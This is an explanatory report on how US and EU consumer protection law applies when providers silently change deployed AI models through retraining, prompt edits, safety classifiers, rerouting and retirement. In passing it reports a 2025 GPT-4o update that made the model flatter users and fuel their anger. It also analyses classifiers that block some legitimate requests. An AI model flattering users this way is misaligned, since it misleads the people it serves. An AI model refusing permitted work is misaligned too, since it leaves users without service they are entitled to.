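# Consumer protection law as a constraint on changing deployed AI models

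## How paid AI services change and what consumer law protects

Consumer protection law limits what businesses may claim when they sell to individuals, which contract terms they may rely on, and what they owe buyers whose purchases turn out worse than promised. It now also covers subscriptions to AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, charge monthly fees for access to models that run on computers the companies control. Both can change a deployed model, one that customers are using through an app or a programming interface, without customers installing or approving anything. By contrast, developers who rely on an ordinary software library normally choose a version, test it and decide when to adopt the next (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026).

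Providers make some of these changes to prevent harm and others to save money or please customers. Most of the relevant law predates chatbots, and nobody has settled whether it helps or hinders the changes that make models safer.

### From Monday to Tuesday

A subscriber might pick a model by name and use it to talk through tax questions. Its answers might be long and specific on Monday but short and cautious on Tuesday, even though the name in the menu and the price haven't changed. Seven kinds of change could explain the difference.

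The provider may have changed the model's weights, the numbers learned in training from which it computes its answers, while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within about a year of its launch. An update that reached all users on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle, so it had not announced the update.

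A provider can also leave the model's weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. This requires no retraining. OpenAI edited the prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the model's flattery, before rolling back the model itself, which took about a day. Even small edits can measurably affect performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction, in its coding tool Claude Code, to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more. When engineers tested the prompt line by line, they found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

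A third possibility is a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as risky. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers on its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

Rerouting means answering a request with a different model from the one the user selected. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing it for conversations on sensitive and emotional topics. Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which the head of ChatGPT said that the switch happened message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported anger among paying users who had chosen another model. Anthropic's version, a year later, shows a notice and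 labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The difference matters in law because an unlabelled switch is a silent change, meaning that users are not told the service is delivering something different.

The model may also do less reasoning per answer. Many current models work through intermediate steps before they reply, and the provider sets how long they spend on them. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI cut thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January 2026. It also mistakenly reduced thinking time for the "Extended" setting, which is meant for harder questions, and did not restore that setting until 4 February. Android Authority reported that OpenAI briefly reduced reasoning again in July 2026 as part of a test.

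Lower usage limits reduce how much service the customer gets, and sometimes its quality. In March 2026 OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking, so a lower limit can feel to them like a weaker model.

The last of the seven possibilities is model retirement, the provider's permanent withdrawal of a model from customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, fifteen days later. Retirement is the most visible of the seven, though existing conversations may continue with a successor model, as GPT-5.1 conversations did in March 2026. Customers can also temporarily lose access without a planned retirement, as those of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did in 2026.

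### Why the reason stays hidden

Some of these changes are safety updates, made to a deployed model or its safeguards mainly to reduce harm. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. Companies make other changes because of cost. OpenAI cited the management of its computing resources when it brought back five-hour usage windows for ChatGPT Plus in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits to slow them down once again* (2026). A court, a regulator or a new statute can also force a change. Many changes are commercial choices, such as the more conversational default personality that OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026.

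Providers can make the same type of change for different reasons. For example, they can reroute a message because it is about suicide or because the requested model is busy. One change can also have several reasons. OpenAI defended the five-hour windows partly as a way to help new users who accidentally used up a week's allowance, and a single retraining may combine many separate adjustments.

The complaints about Claude in the spring of 2026 show how little users can work out alone. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, published by Axios, quoted a senior director at the chip maker AMD who no longer trusted Claude with complex engineering. Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power for a stronger model. Anthropic denied this, and another theory was that people had grown used to the product and begun to notice its flaws. Anthropic later traced the reports to three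 separate causes in Claude Code and related products: a lower default for reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions, and the prompt change described above. The users were therefore right that something had worsened. Nothing in Anthropic's account supports their theory about the motive, but only Anthropic could have confirmed it. The company had at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the problems users reported.

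Subscribers cannot reliably find out which model they are using by asking it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several openly available models about their size and numerical precision, and got correct answers less than 5% of the time. A false identity planted in the system prompt usually changed the name a model gave. The researchers also trained text classifiers to tell the output of full models from that of compressed, cheaper copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance. The provider's promise that ChatGPT will name the active model may well be true, but subscribers cannot verify it from the chat window.

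Published records fill little of the gap. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine AI companies on what they disclose after release. Among the seven that run both a chatbot and a programming interface, none states which dated version of a model serves the chatbot. Only two of the nine flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. Leaving out these changes makes it harder for providers to get credit for acting on safety, because a customer who sees only shorter answers has no reason to assume a good motive.

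### What the subscriber has bought

A subscriber buys access to a service for a period and does not receive a copy to keep. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) grant only the right to access and use the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) likewise let customers use services that OpenAI continues to own. Neither contract promises that the current version will remain available. Anthropic's terms fix the fee for the current subscription period but allow the contents of the subscription to change.

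A fixed price can therefore buy less usage over time. In September 2026 OpenAI told existing subscribers to its $200 plan that their usage allowance would fall after 29 October. In *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI attributed the smaller allowance to more efficient models and kept the price at $200. On 29 October it cancelled the reduction, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. This happened without court action, but the month of notice gave customers time to complain or leave.

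How much money a subscriber can lose when a model changes depends on the plan. A monthly subscriber loses at most a few weeks' fees before the next chance to cancel, and OpenAI sells its Pro plans only by the month. Someone who prepaid for a year in January and sees the model change in February still has most of that money at stake. Under Anthropic's terms, subscribers who cancel normally get no refund but keep access until the paid period ends. Free users have no fee to recover, but they can still be victims of a misleading claim, and European Union contract law protects some of them because they provide personal data instead of paying.

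Businesses that build on the programming interface sign separate commercial terms, and much consumer law does not cover them. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), for instance, governs contracts between traders and consumers. Some countries extend certain protections to small firms.

Programmers have less legal protection than consumers but often get a more stable product. All nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample give programmers version identifiers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but not from its programming interface. The faults in Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's programming interface, and Anthropic reroutes a programmer's blocked request only if the programmer has opted in. Consumers have less information with which to use their stronger legal protections.

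### Four legal questions

A lawyer for the Tuesday subscriber would first ask whether the provider misled her. Under United States law, a deceptive practice is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice. A sales page that promises one named model while the service delivers another is easy to identify as deceptive. Whether silence is deceptive is harder to judge, and depends largely on whether the provider left out a material change, meaning one important enough to affect a decision to buy or stay. Clear and timely notice largely answers this complaint.

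A practice can also be unfair without any false statement. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A monthly subscriber who can cancel next week will struggle to show that the injury was unavoidable, while a customer locked into a prepaid year has a better argument. Safety can count as a benefit, since a block on weapons-related requests protects other people, whereas a covert switch to a cheaper model mainly benefits the seller.

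Another question is whether the contract validly allowed the change. OpenAI's terms allow changes for reasons including safety, security and new legal requirements, as well as changes made "in the usual course of developing our Services", which covers nearly anything. Even if a consumer has agreed to such a clause, courts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia can refuse to enforce it if it is unfair. The EU also has a specific rule on modifying digital services. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of generative AI contracts, argues that a provider's claim that a change is beneficial should depend on whether the benefit reaches consumers and whether they hear about it.

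Under EU law, a changed digital service must still match its contract and what consumers may reasonably expect. This requirement, called conformity, applies to the service as delivered, whatever the provider's motives. Reasonable expectations are hard to define for a product whose answers vary from one attempt to the next, and *Terms of (Ab)Use* adds that the contracts disclaim every assurance about quality and give consumers no means of judging it. American law has no close equivalent to the conformity requirement for online services.

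The same change can satisfy one legal test and fail another. For example, giving a month's warning before retiring a model may defeat a claim of deception but still leave an annual subscriber with a service that no longer matches the contract.

### Who can act, and what they can obtain

| Question | Who can act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Was the buyer misled? | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general in the US; national consumer authorities elsewhere; consumers themselves under many state and national laws | Orders to stop, refunds or damages, in some cases penalties |
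| Was the conduct unfair? | Largely the same bodies; private claims depend more on the state or country | Much the same, often with conditions on future conduct |
| Did the contract allow the change? | The customer; agencies and consumer associations that challenge standard terms | Loss of the clause, damages for breach, an order against further use |
| Does the service still conform? | The customer; in the EU also consumer associations | A cure, a lower price, or an end to the contract |

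The national authorities include the Competition and Markets Authority in the United Kingdom and the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. In the United States, individuals cannot sue under the statute that the FTC enforces, so they rely on state law. Class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, are very important there because one subscriber's loss is usually too small to justify a lawsuit. OpenAI's terms for US customers bar class actions and send most disputes to individual arbitration, a private substitute for court, although a customer can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. Such clauses do not bind an agency or an attorney general. Customers in the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area have different terms.

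A refund leaves a safety update in place. But the EU directive's article on *Remedies for lack of conformity* also entitles consumers to have the service brought back into conformity, which could mean undoing the update if it caused the shortfall. The provider doesn't have to do this if it would be impossible or disproportionately costly. The consumer can then get a price reduction or, if the defect is serious enough, end the contract.

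### What different sources can establish

Statutes and directives set the rule but rarely explain how a judge should apply "reasonable expectations" to a chatbot. Judges and agencies have applied such standards to other products that sellers altered after the sale, and those decisions are useful to the extent that the products are comparable to a chatbot. Contracts list the powers a provider reserved, but they do not show how it used them or settle whether it misled anyone. *Terms of (Ab)Use* notes that deciding whether a provider misled consumers would require examining the marketing and what consumers learned before they paid.

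Technical tests can detect changes that no one announced. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Such a test can establish that behaviour changed, but it cannot show whether the cause was retraining or a new system prompt, or whether the motive was safety or commercial. Evidence of motive comes mainly from providers' own release notes and post-mortems, and providers have a stake in how their changes are seen, even when they admit mistakes.

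Studies of users can help establish injury and materiality by showing whether people merely disliked a change or lost something they had relied on. A detailed case study shows how notice, refunds and safety reasons interact at one company. Pending lawsuits provide allegations and sometimes internal documents, but no court findings yet. Whether the law speeds or delays safety updates is hardest to document because providers don't publish release notes for updates they abandon on legal advice, so arguments about this have to rest mostly on incentives.

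## United States rules on unfair practices, subscriptions and changed terms

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Congress kept the wording general on purpose, and the FTC has had to work out what it requires.

### How a change can mislead

The FTC (1983) set out its deception test in a letter to the chairman of a House committee. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material.

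The FTC does not have to prove that a claim actually misled anyone. Leaving out a fact is also deceptive if disclosing it would have kept a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading people. But the agency has said that some omissions are lawful even when disclosure would have helped consumers. So anyone alleging that an unannounced model change is deceptive has to identify the claim or expectation that the silence made misleading. This is easy when a provider reroutes users to another model without labelling the switch, but harder after a small retraining, because the provider may never have described the behaviour that changed.

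Reasonableness depends partly on the audience, so if a company markets a model to programmers, the FTC asks how a reasonable programmer would understand the advertisement. It looks at the overall impression, so accurate fine print may not correct a false headline. It generally doesn't challenge obvious exaggeration, which probably includes "Our smartest model yet" but not measurable claims. Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, gave the example of Workado, a company selling a tool that detects AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy when its internal tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing.

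The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and often presumes the same of information about a product's cost or central characteristics. Mufarrige, who directs the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described price and function as primary characteristics and privacy as often secondary. What a model will answer is surely part of its function. He also said that drivers don't need to know how their engines work. By the same reasoning, a provider doesn't have to list every adjustment to a model's weights, but should disclose those that noticeably change what subscribers get.

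One passage in the 1983 letter favours providers. The FTC looks closely before bringing a deception case over a product that is cheap, frequently purchased and easy to evaluate, because the seller depends on repeat customers. A $20 monthly subscription is fairly cheap and often renewed, but it isn't easy to evaluate, because both users and researchers are bad at telling which model has answered them.

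### How a change can be unfair

The FTC set out its test for unfair practices in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress wrote the test into law in 1994 at 15 U.S.C. § 45(n). Under the test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss can qualify if it falls on many people, which matters for services with millions of subscribers. Emotional harm does not ordinarily qualify, so someone grieving for a retired model would have trouble proving unfairness without some other injury.

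The FTC normally expects people to protect themselves by shopping around. It intervenes when a seller obstructs their choice, for example by withholding critical information about performance. Failing to disclose a change can therefore support an unfairness claim as well as a deception claim, because customers can't avoid a change they don't know about.

The benefits element gives safety updates most of their protection. The FTC looks at net effects and counts the burdens a legal remedy would impose, including weaker incentives to innovate. But section 45(n) refers to benefits "to consumers or to competition", while a block on weapons-related requests mainly protects people who may never have used the product. A provider could reply that those people are consumers too. It could also cite public policy against weapons proliferation, which the FTC may consider as evidence but not as the primary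 basis for its decision.

The FTC's recent handling of AI also suggests that it is cautious about unfairness claims. In December 2025 it set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write product reviews. Mufarrige explained that the agency had charged Rytr with unfairness without showing that injury was likely and had ignored the benefits of AI. On that reasoning, the FTC seems unlikely to call a well-tested safety classifier unfair, although its 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs raises separate questions about deception.

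### What the FTC can obtain

Fair (2019) described Section 13(b) of the FTC Act as a power to sue in federal court to stop an unlawful practice. For decades the agency also used it to recover money for consumers, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) gives the agency no such power. The FTC can still obtain money by other routes, but most are slower or narrower.

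| Route | What the FTC must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court under Section 13(b) | A current or imminent violation | An order to stop, without refunds |
| The FTC's own proceedings | An unfair or deceptive practice | An order to stop |
| A later suit under Section 19 | A final order, and conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent | Refunds or damages |
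| A suit over a broken FTC rule, or a statute that Congress enforces like one | A violation, plus actual or implied knowledge for penalties | Refunds, damages and civil penalties |
| A suit over a broken FTC order | A violation of the order | Civil penalties |

Companies can also agree to pay as part of a settlement. The statute sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 per violation, which inflation adjustments have raised above $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. But a first violation of Section 5 carries no penalty. So if a provider silently changed a model, the FTC could fairly quickly get an order requiring honest disclosure, but it would struggle to get refunds unless it could prove dishonesty or show that the provider had broken a more specific law.

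### Changing a promise after people have relied on it

Gateway Learning sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading products for children. In its privacy policy, quoted in the FTC's complaint (2004), the company promised to notify customers of material changes and let them opt out by email. It also promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2004). The FTC alleged that Gateway nevertheless rented information about parents, and the age range and gender of their children, to marketers. Gateway allegedly then posted a new policy permitting this and applied it to information it had collected under the old one.

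The FTC called both the original promise and the promise to announce changes deceptive. It called the retroactive use of the new policy unfair because customers received unwanted mail and calls they couldn't reasonably have avoided. An FTC press release described the case as the agency's first against a company over a material change to a privacy policy.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2004) required Gateway to get customers' opt-in consent before applying any future material change to information it already held. Gateway also had to give up $4,608 in profits. The company settled without admitting that it had broken the law, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The statute prevents the FTC from using a consent order to seek penalties from other companies that do the same thing. The order is good evidence of how the FTC reads Section 5, but it doesn't bind courts.

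The FTC used the same theory against Facebook. In December 2009 Facebook made its users' names, profile pictures, friend lists and some other details public, overriding their existing privacy settings. About 586,000 users had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile information. Facebook made everyone click through a "Privacy Wizard", where it said the changes would give them more control. The FTC (2012) alleged that the wizard was deceptive because it did not adequately disclose that users' old choices would stop working. It separately alleged that applying the changes to information already collected was unfair.

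Under the settlement, Facebook had to obtain express consent before sharing such information in ways that materially exceeded users' settings. When a member of the public asked for a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek penalties for the original violations but could do so if Facebook broke the order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order.

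In February 2024, FTC staff applied this history to AI companies in a post on the agency's technology blog. They warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using customers' data for AI training and disclose this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms of service or privacy policy. They added that customers drawn in by a promise may have little recourse if the company abandons it, because switching between digital services can be difficult. The post creates no new law, and it addresses the use of data, not changes to AI models.

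The deception part of this reasoning applies quite easily to model behaviour. A company that promises to announce material changes and then makes one silently has done what the FTC accused Gateway of doing. The Facebook case shows that a cheerfully worded notice can also be deceptive. A provider that announces a "more helpful" model while hiding that it now refuses a whole category of work would face a similar complaint. If function matters more to buyers than privacy, as Mufarrige suggests, materiality should be easier to prove.

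The unfairness half of the Gateway case applies less well to chatbots. Gateway's customers had handed over their information in reliance on a specific promise and could not take it back. A monthly chatbot subscriber has usually received no comparable promise about the model's behaviour and can cancel before paying again. Someone who has paid for a year is much closer to the position of Gateway's customers, because the company already has her money. FTC actions involving the pest-control company Orkin and the smart-home hub Revolv are also useful because they concern services and devices, not data.

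The opt-in consent required in Gateway is the part of the case that fits model updates worst. Consent works for data because a company can leave one person's records alone. But if every user could refuse a safety classifier, the people it was meant to stop would refuse it. A court or agency that required consent would therefore make many safety updates pointless. Requiring notice instead would leave them effective.

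### Whether a changed model is a change in terms

The most important federal statute on subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010. It covers online sales with a "negative option", where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before obtaining billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek penalties for ROSCA violations as it can for violations of its own rules, so the statute became more useful to the agency after AMG. According to Mufarrige, the FTC's case against Amazon alone produced $2.5 billion, including more than $1.5 billion for consumers.

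Most ROSCA cases are about billing and cancellation. The statute would matter much more for AI models if "material terms" included what the product does. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) gives that reading some support. The FTC and a group of states had sued Uber over Uber One, a subscription costing $9.99 a month or $96 a year, alleging, among other things, that Uber had failed to disclose the subscription's "true benefits and savings". The judge let that claim proceed because customers might have thought an advertised saving of $25 a month already accounted for the fee. He had to accept the allegations as true at that stage, and he did not discuss products that change later.

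Even on a broad reading, ROSCA's disclosure duty applies before the seller obtains billing information. If a provider describes its model accurately in January and changes it in March, the January disclosure was still accurate. A subscriber could argue that each renewal needs informed consent. In an earlier case against Adobe, which the Uber judge quoted, another judge held that the relevant time for consumer action is renewal, not purchase. But the judge in the Adobe case was deciding whether ROSCA covered automatic renewals at all, and a duty to describe the product again every month would extend that holding considerably.

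The FTC's "click to cancel" rule, adopted in 2024, would have helped subscribers more. Its best-known part required companies to make cancelling as easy as signing up, but the rule also prohibited misrepresenting any material fact when selling a subscription, including facts about the underlying product. Under it, the FTC could have sought refunds and penalties for false claims about a model without first winning an order. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, but the court did not hold that its substance was unlawful.

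On 11 March 2026 the FTC started again by requesting public comment on whether and how to amend its much older Negative Option Rule. This early stage of rulemaking imposes no new duties. Mufarrige said he supports only narrow rules based on strong evidence, so another general ban on misrepresentation looks unlikely.

California's Automatic Renewal Law requires a business to send customers a clear notice, including how to cancel, before it makes a material change to the terms of an automatic renewal or continuous service. If a new safety classifier counts as such a change, a provider could not lawfully switch it on first and tell its Californian customers the next day, which would seriously hinder its response to an emergency.

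Adding a classifier probably doesn't count as a change to the subscription terms. The law requires sign-up disclosures about renewal, recurring charges, length, cancellation and any minimum purchase, and a classifier changes how the service performs without changing any of those terms. California has also added a notice period of 7 to 30 days for changes in fees, but not for changes in quality. The answer could be different if the subscription terms name a model or guarantee an amount of use, because removing that model or cutting that allowance would change something the customer had agreed to in writing.

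### State laws that subscribers can use themselves

Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic UDAP*, found state versions of Section 5 in all fifty states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Of these, only Puerto Rico gives consumers no right to sue. Many states let successful plaintiffs recover their lawyers' fees or a multiple of their losses. But five states do not let consumers recover lawyers' fees, and Mississippi has added so many restrictions that the right to sue has almost disappeared.

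California's Unfair Competition Law, one of three state statutes that plaintiffs often use together, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its "unlawful" part lets plaintiffs sue over violations of other laws. Subscribers use it to enforce the Automatic Renewal Law, since a state appeals court held in *Mayron v. Google* (2020) that the renewal law gives them no direct right to sue. A plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and can recover what she paid but not damages for other losses.

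The False Advertising Law prohibits statements that a business knows, or should know, are untrue or misleading. It offers private plaintiffs similar remedies. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act goes further and allows damages, punitive damages and lawyers' fees. It lists specific prohibited practices, such as claiming that a service has characteristics or a quality it lacks. Before seeking damages, a customer must give the business 30 days to correct the problem. Some federal judges have held that software is neither a "good" nor a "service" under the Act, so an AI company may argue that the Act doesn't apply.

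All three are strongest when the plaintiff can quote something the company told her. Subscribers have brought class actions of this kind against AI companies, and those cases are still pending. A false statement is still false if the provider changed the model for safety reasons, but those reasons could matter when a court decides whether a practice was unfair.

### A safety classifier added overnight

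Suppose a provider adds a new safety classifier. It stops many dangerous requests, but it also blocks 3% of one subscriber's legitimate ones. Each month she pays $20 and makes 500 legitimate requests, so she loses 15 answers. The provider did not announce the change and has never advertised how rarely its models refuse requests.

Her deception claim is weak. She would have to show that the provider's silence made a claim or reasonable expectation false, and most chatbot users know that chatbots refuse some requests. Materiality would depend on which requests the classifier blocks. Fifteen scattered refusals might not affect anyone's decision to keep subscribing, but fifteen during a security audit could make the subscription useless to her. Her case would be stronger if she couldn't see the blocks, for instance because the provider silently rerouted those requests to a weaker model under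 the original name.

Unfairness is also difficult to prove. Three per cent of a $20 monthly subscription is 60 cents, or $600,000 a month across a million subscribers with the same experience, which the FTC could treat as substantial. But a subscriber can see the refusals and cancel before her next payment. The provider can also argue that the classifier prevented harm. That argument is much stronger if the provider tested the classifier before launch and can show how many dangerous requests it catches for each legitimate one it blocks. ROSCA adds little, since the provider described the subscription accurately when she signed up, and the California renewal law probably does not apply.

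If the provider tells subscribers on the morning of the update that some legitimate requests may now fail, most of the deception claim disappears, and subscribers can more easily avoid the injury. The notice doesn't have to explain how the classifier works, so it need not help anyone evade the classifier. But it must be honest about the disadvantages, as the Facebook case shows. Under Section 5, notice at the time of the change should usually be enough, so the provider would not have to delay the update. Only an aggressive reading of California's renewal law would require notice beforehand.

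Suppose the provider had advertised that its model "never blocks legitimate security research". The FTC would presume that this is material because it is an express claim about function. Anyone who subscribes after midnight because of that advertisement would have a strong case. A general warning in the terms of service would probably not help the provider, because in the Uber case the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doubted that fine print could correct a prominent promise. But the same judge accepted a clear qualification when he dismissed the claim about free delivery on "eligible" orders, so "Supports security research, subject to safety limits" would be much safer wording.

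People who subscribed before midnight read the advertisement while it was still true, so they would have to show that the provider already planned the classifier or that "never" was a promise about the future. The provider's good intentions would not defeat their claim. The Uber judge cited a ruling that the FTC need not prove that a company knew its statement was false or intended to defraud. Still, the provider is liable because of the advertisement, so it can keep the classifier and take the advertisement down the same night.

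Finally, suppose she prepaid $240 for the year in January and the classifier arrived at the start of February. She has $220 worth of service left, and 3% of that is $6.60, but if the blocks ruin the product for her particular work, she may have lost most of the $220. Without a right to a refund, she can't avoid the loss by cancelling, so the reasoning in Gateway helps her most here. She could still lose on the benefits element if the classifier prevents serious harm. If she also bought the plan because of the "never blocks" advertisement, she would have her strongest case, and could sue under California's statutes for some of her money back.

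The provider can largely remove the problem by refunding the unused months to anyone who wants to leave. That makes the injury avoidable, and the classifier can stay on for everyone else.

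## The FTC's 2026 proposal on steering AI outputs

The FTC's earlier AI cases, such as the one against Workado, were about companies' claims for their products. On 1 July, the agency proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which covers what companies train their products to do. The agency thinks a company probably deceives its users if it steers a model's answers toward an aim they don't know about and wouldn't expect. The FTC was mostly thinking about politics, but nearly every safety update also steers a model's answers toward some aim.

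### Origin and status

The proposal began with Executive Order 14365, which President Trump issued on 11 December 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the FTC to explain how Section 5 displaces state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example, saying the act could "force AI models to produce false results". In effect, the FTC started with a conclusion about state law and had to build a consumer protection argument for it, which explains some of the gaps in the argument.

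The commission approved the proposal 2-0 and took comments until 31 July. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) quoted its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asking to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

### The argument

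The law firms Steptoe and Spencer Fane, the latter in *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), describe an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies say or imply that their models aim at the best answer that current technology and resources allow.
2. Users rely on this. The FTC cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. A company that deliberately trains a model toward some other aim, without telling users, gives them something worse than they had reason to expect. That is probably a material deception.
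4. The company's motive makes no difference. Profit, public pressure, political conviction and obedience to a state law are all equally bad excuses.
5. A state law that demands such steering therefore requires companies to deceive people. It conflicts with Section 5 and gives way under preemption, the displacement of state law by conflicting federal law.

The fourth step is settled law, as Sayyed (2026) accepts in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Sayyed directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021 and supports parts of the proposal. This step should also worry safety teams most, because a good reason for making a change doesn't excuse hiding it. The proposal relies only on deception, so the benefits that can justify a safety classifier in an unfairness case don't count here.

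The first step is much weaker. The FTC infers a single promise, made by a whole industry, partly from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed regards these as the sort of obvious exaggeration that the FTC normally ignores. He argues that, under its own 1983 letter, the agency needs evidence, such as surveys, of what each company's customers understand by this language. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that providers warn users about mistakes. Anthropic's terms, for instance, tell users to confirm answers independently. This is a limited defense, because a warning about mistakes doesn't tell users that a provider has deliberately altered the outputs.

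The 90% figure shows that people trust AI answers, but it does not show what they think the model is trying to do. They might trust a model just as much if they expected it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC partly concedes this in passages that Sayyed quotes, accepting that AI systems "are likely to simultaneously pursue multiple objectives" and that this often matches what consumers expect. The theory therefore depends on which aims users expect, and the FTC offers no test for that. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) reproduces a footnote in which the agency admits that the line "may be difficult to draw" but insists that a model forced to put one ideology above everything else has crossed it.

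### What the FTC permits

The proposal doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. The FTC treats hallucinations, which are confident but false answers, as a limit of the technology, though it warns that a company can still deceive people about how often they happen. The law firm ZwillGen points out in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that developers partly choose the hallucination rate, because they decide how readily a model guesses when it is unsure. An update that makes a model express uncertainty more often should be safe under the FTC's theory, since it serves accuracy. But if a company deliberately made its model guess more because customers dislike hearing "I don't know", it isn't obvious whether the FTC would call the extra errors hallucinations or steering.

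The proposal also contains two exceptions, which Sayyed locates in footnote 40. The first covers refusals to produce certain unlawful content. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) quotes the FTC's reasoning that reasonable consumers would not expect a system to output content that is "clearly and unequivocally not protected by the First Amendment". The second covers limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, according to Sayyed, or to prevent cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane.

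The free speech exception is narrower than it sounds. ICLE's list of unprotected categories includes defamation, fraud, perjury and speech integral to criminal conduct. Most information that is dangerous falls outside these categories, because American law generally protects publishing technical facts, including ones a criminal could use. The phrase "clearly and unequivocally" narrows the exception further, since it seems to exclude every doubtful case.

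Sayyed objects that neither exception follows from the argument. If a hidden safety refusal frustrates a user's request, the provider has steered her away from her aim, just as it would by adding an undisclosed political goal to the answer. He asks the FTC to state that safety training, and refusals consistent with a provider's disclosed policies, do not violate Section 5. Because Sayyed is a former FTC official, his request suggests that the draft leaves this question open.

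A company may generally steer its model as it likes if it discloses this clearly enough to change what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. More surprising aims require more prominent notice. Steptoe finds little guidance on what would be adequate in practice, and Arnold & Porter doubts whether a company could simply announce that its outputs comply with the law. The FTC insists on persistent notice, which matters especially for a deployed model because the provider can add an aim long after a subscriber has read the original description.

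### Four safety updates

An update that makes a model flatter people less also makes it more accurate, so it ought to fare well under the FTC's theory. ZwillGen asks whether a developer who trains a model to resist a user's bias has overridden the user's objectives or prevented an inaccuracy. The answer depends on the request, since someone who asks whether her business plan is sound wants a true answer. A user who wants encouragement before an interview may get less of it after the update, but the FTC seems unlikely to sue over that.

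The theory better fits the opposite change, in which a company secretly trains its model to flatter people so that they keep subscribing. That company would be putting an undisclosed commercial aim ahead of accuracy. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably wouldn't fit, because OpenAI does not appear to have intended the flattery, and the FTC is concerned with deliberate steering.

It is less certain that the proposal would let AI models refuse dangerous biology questions. If a user says he wants to poison a city's water, his request probably falls within the free speech exception. A student's question about how viruses spread doesn't, but a safety classifier may block it too. The published accounts of footnote 40 don't mention a biological equivalent of the cybersecurity exception, which is strange because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than a cyberattack.

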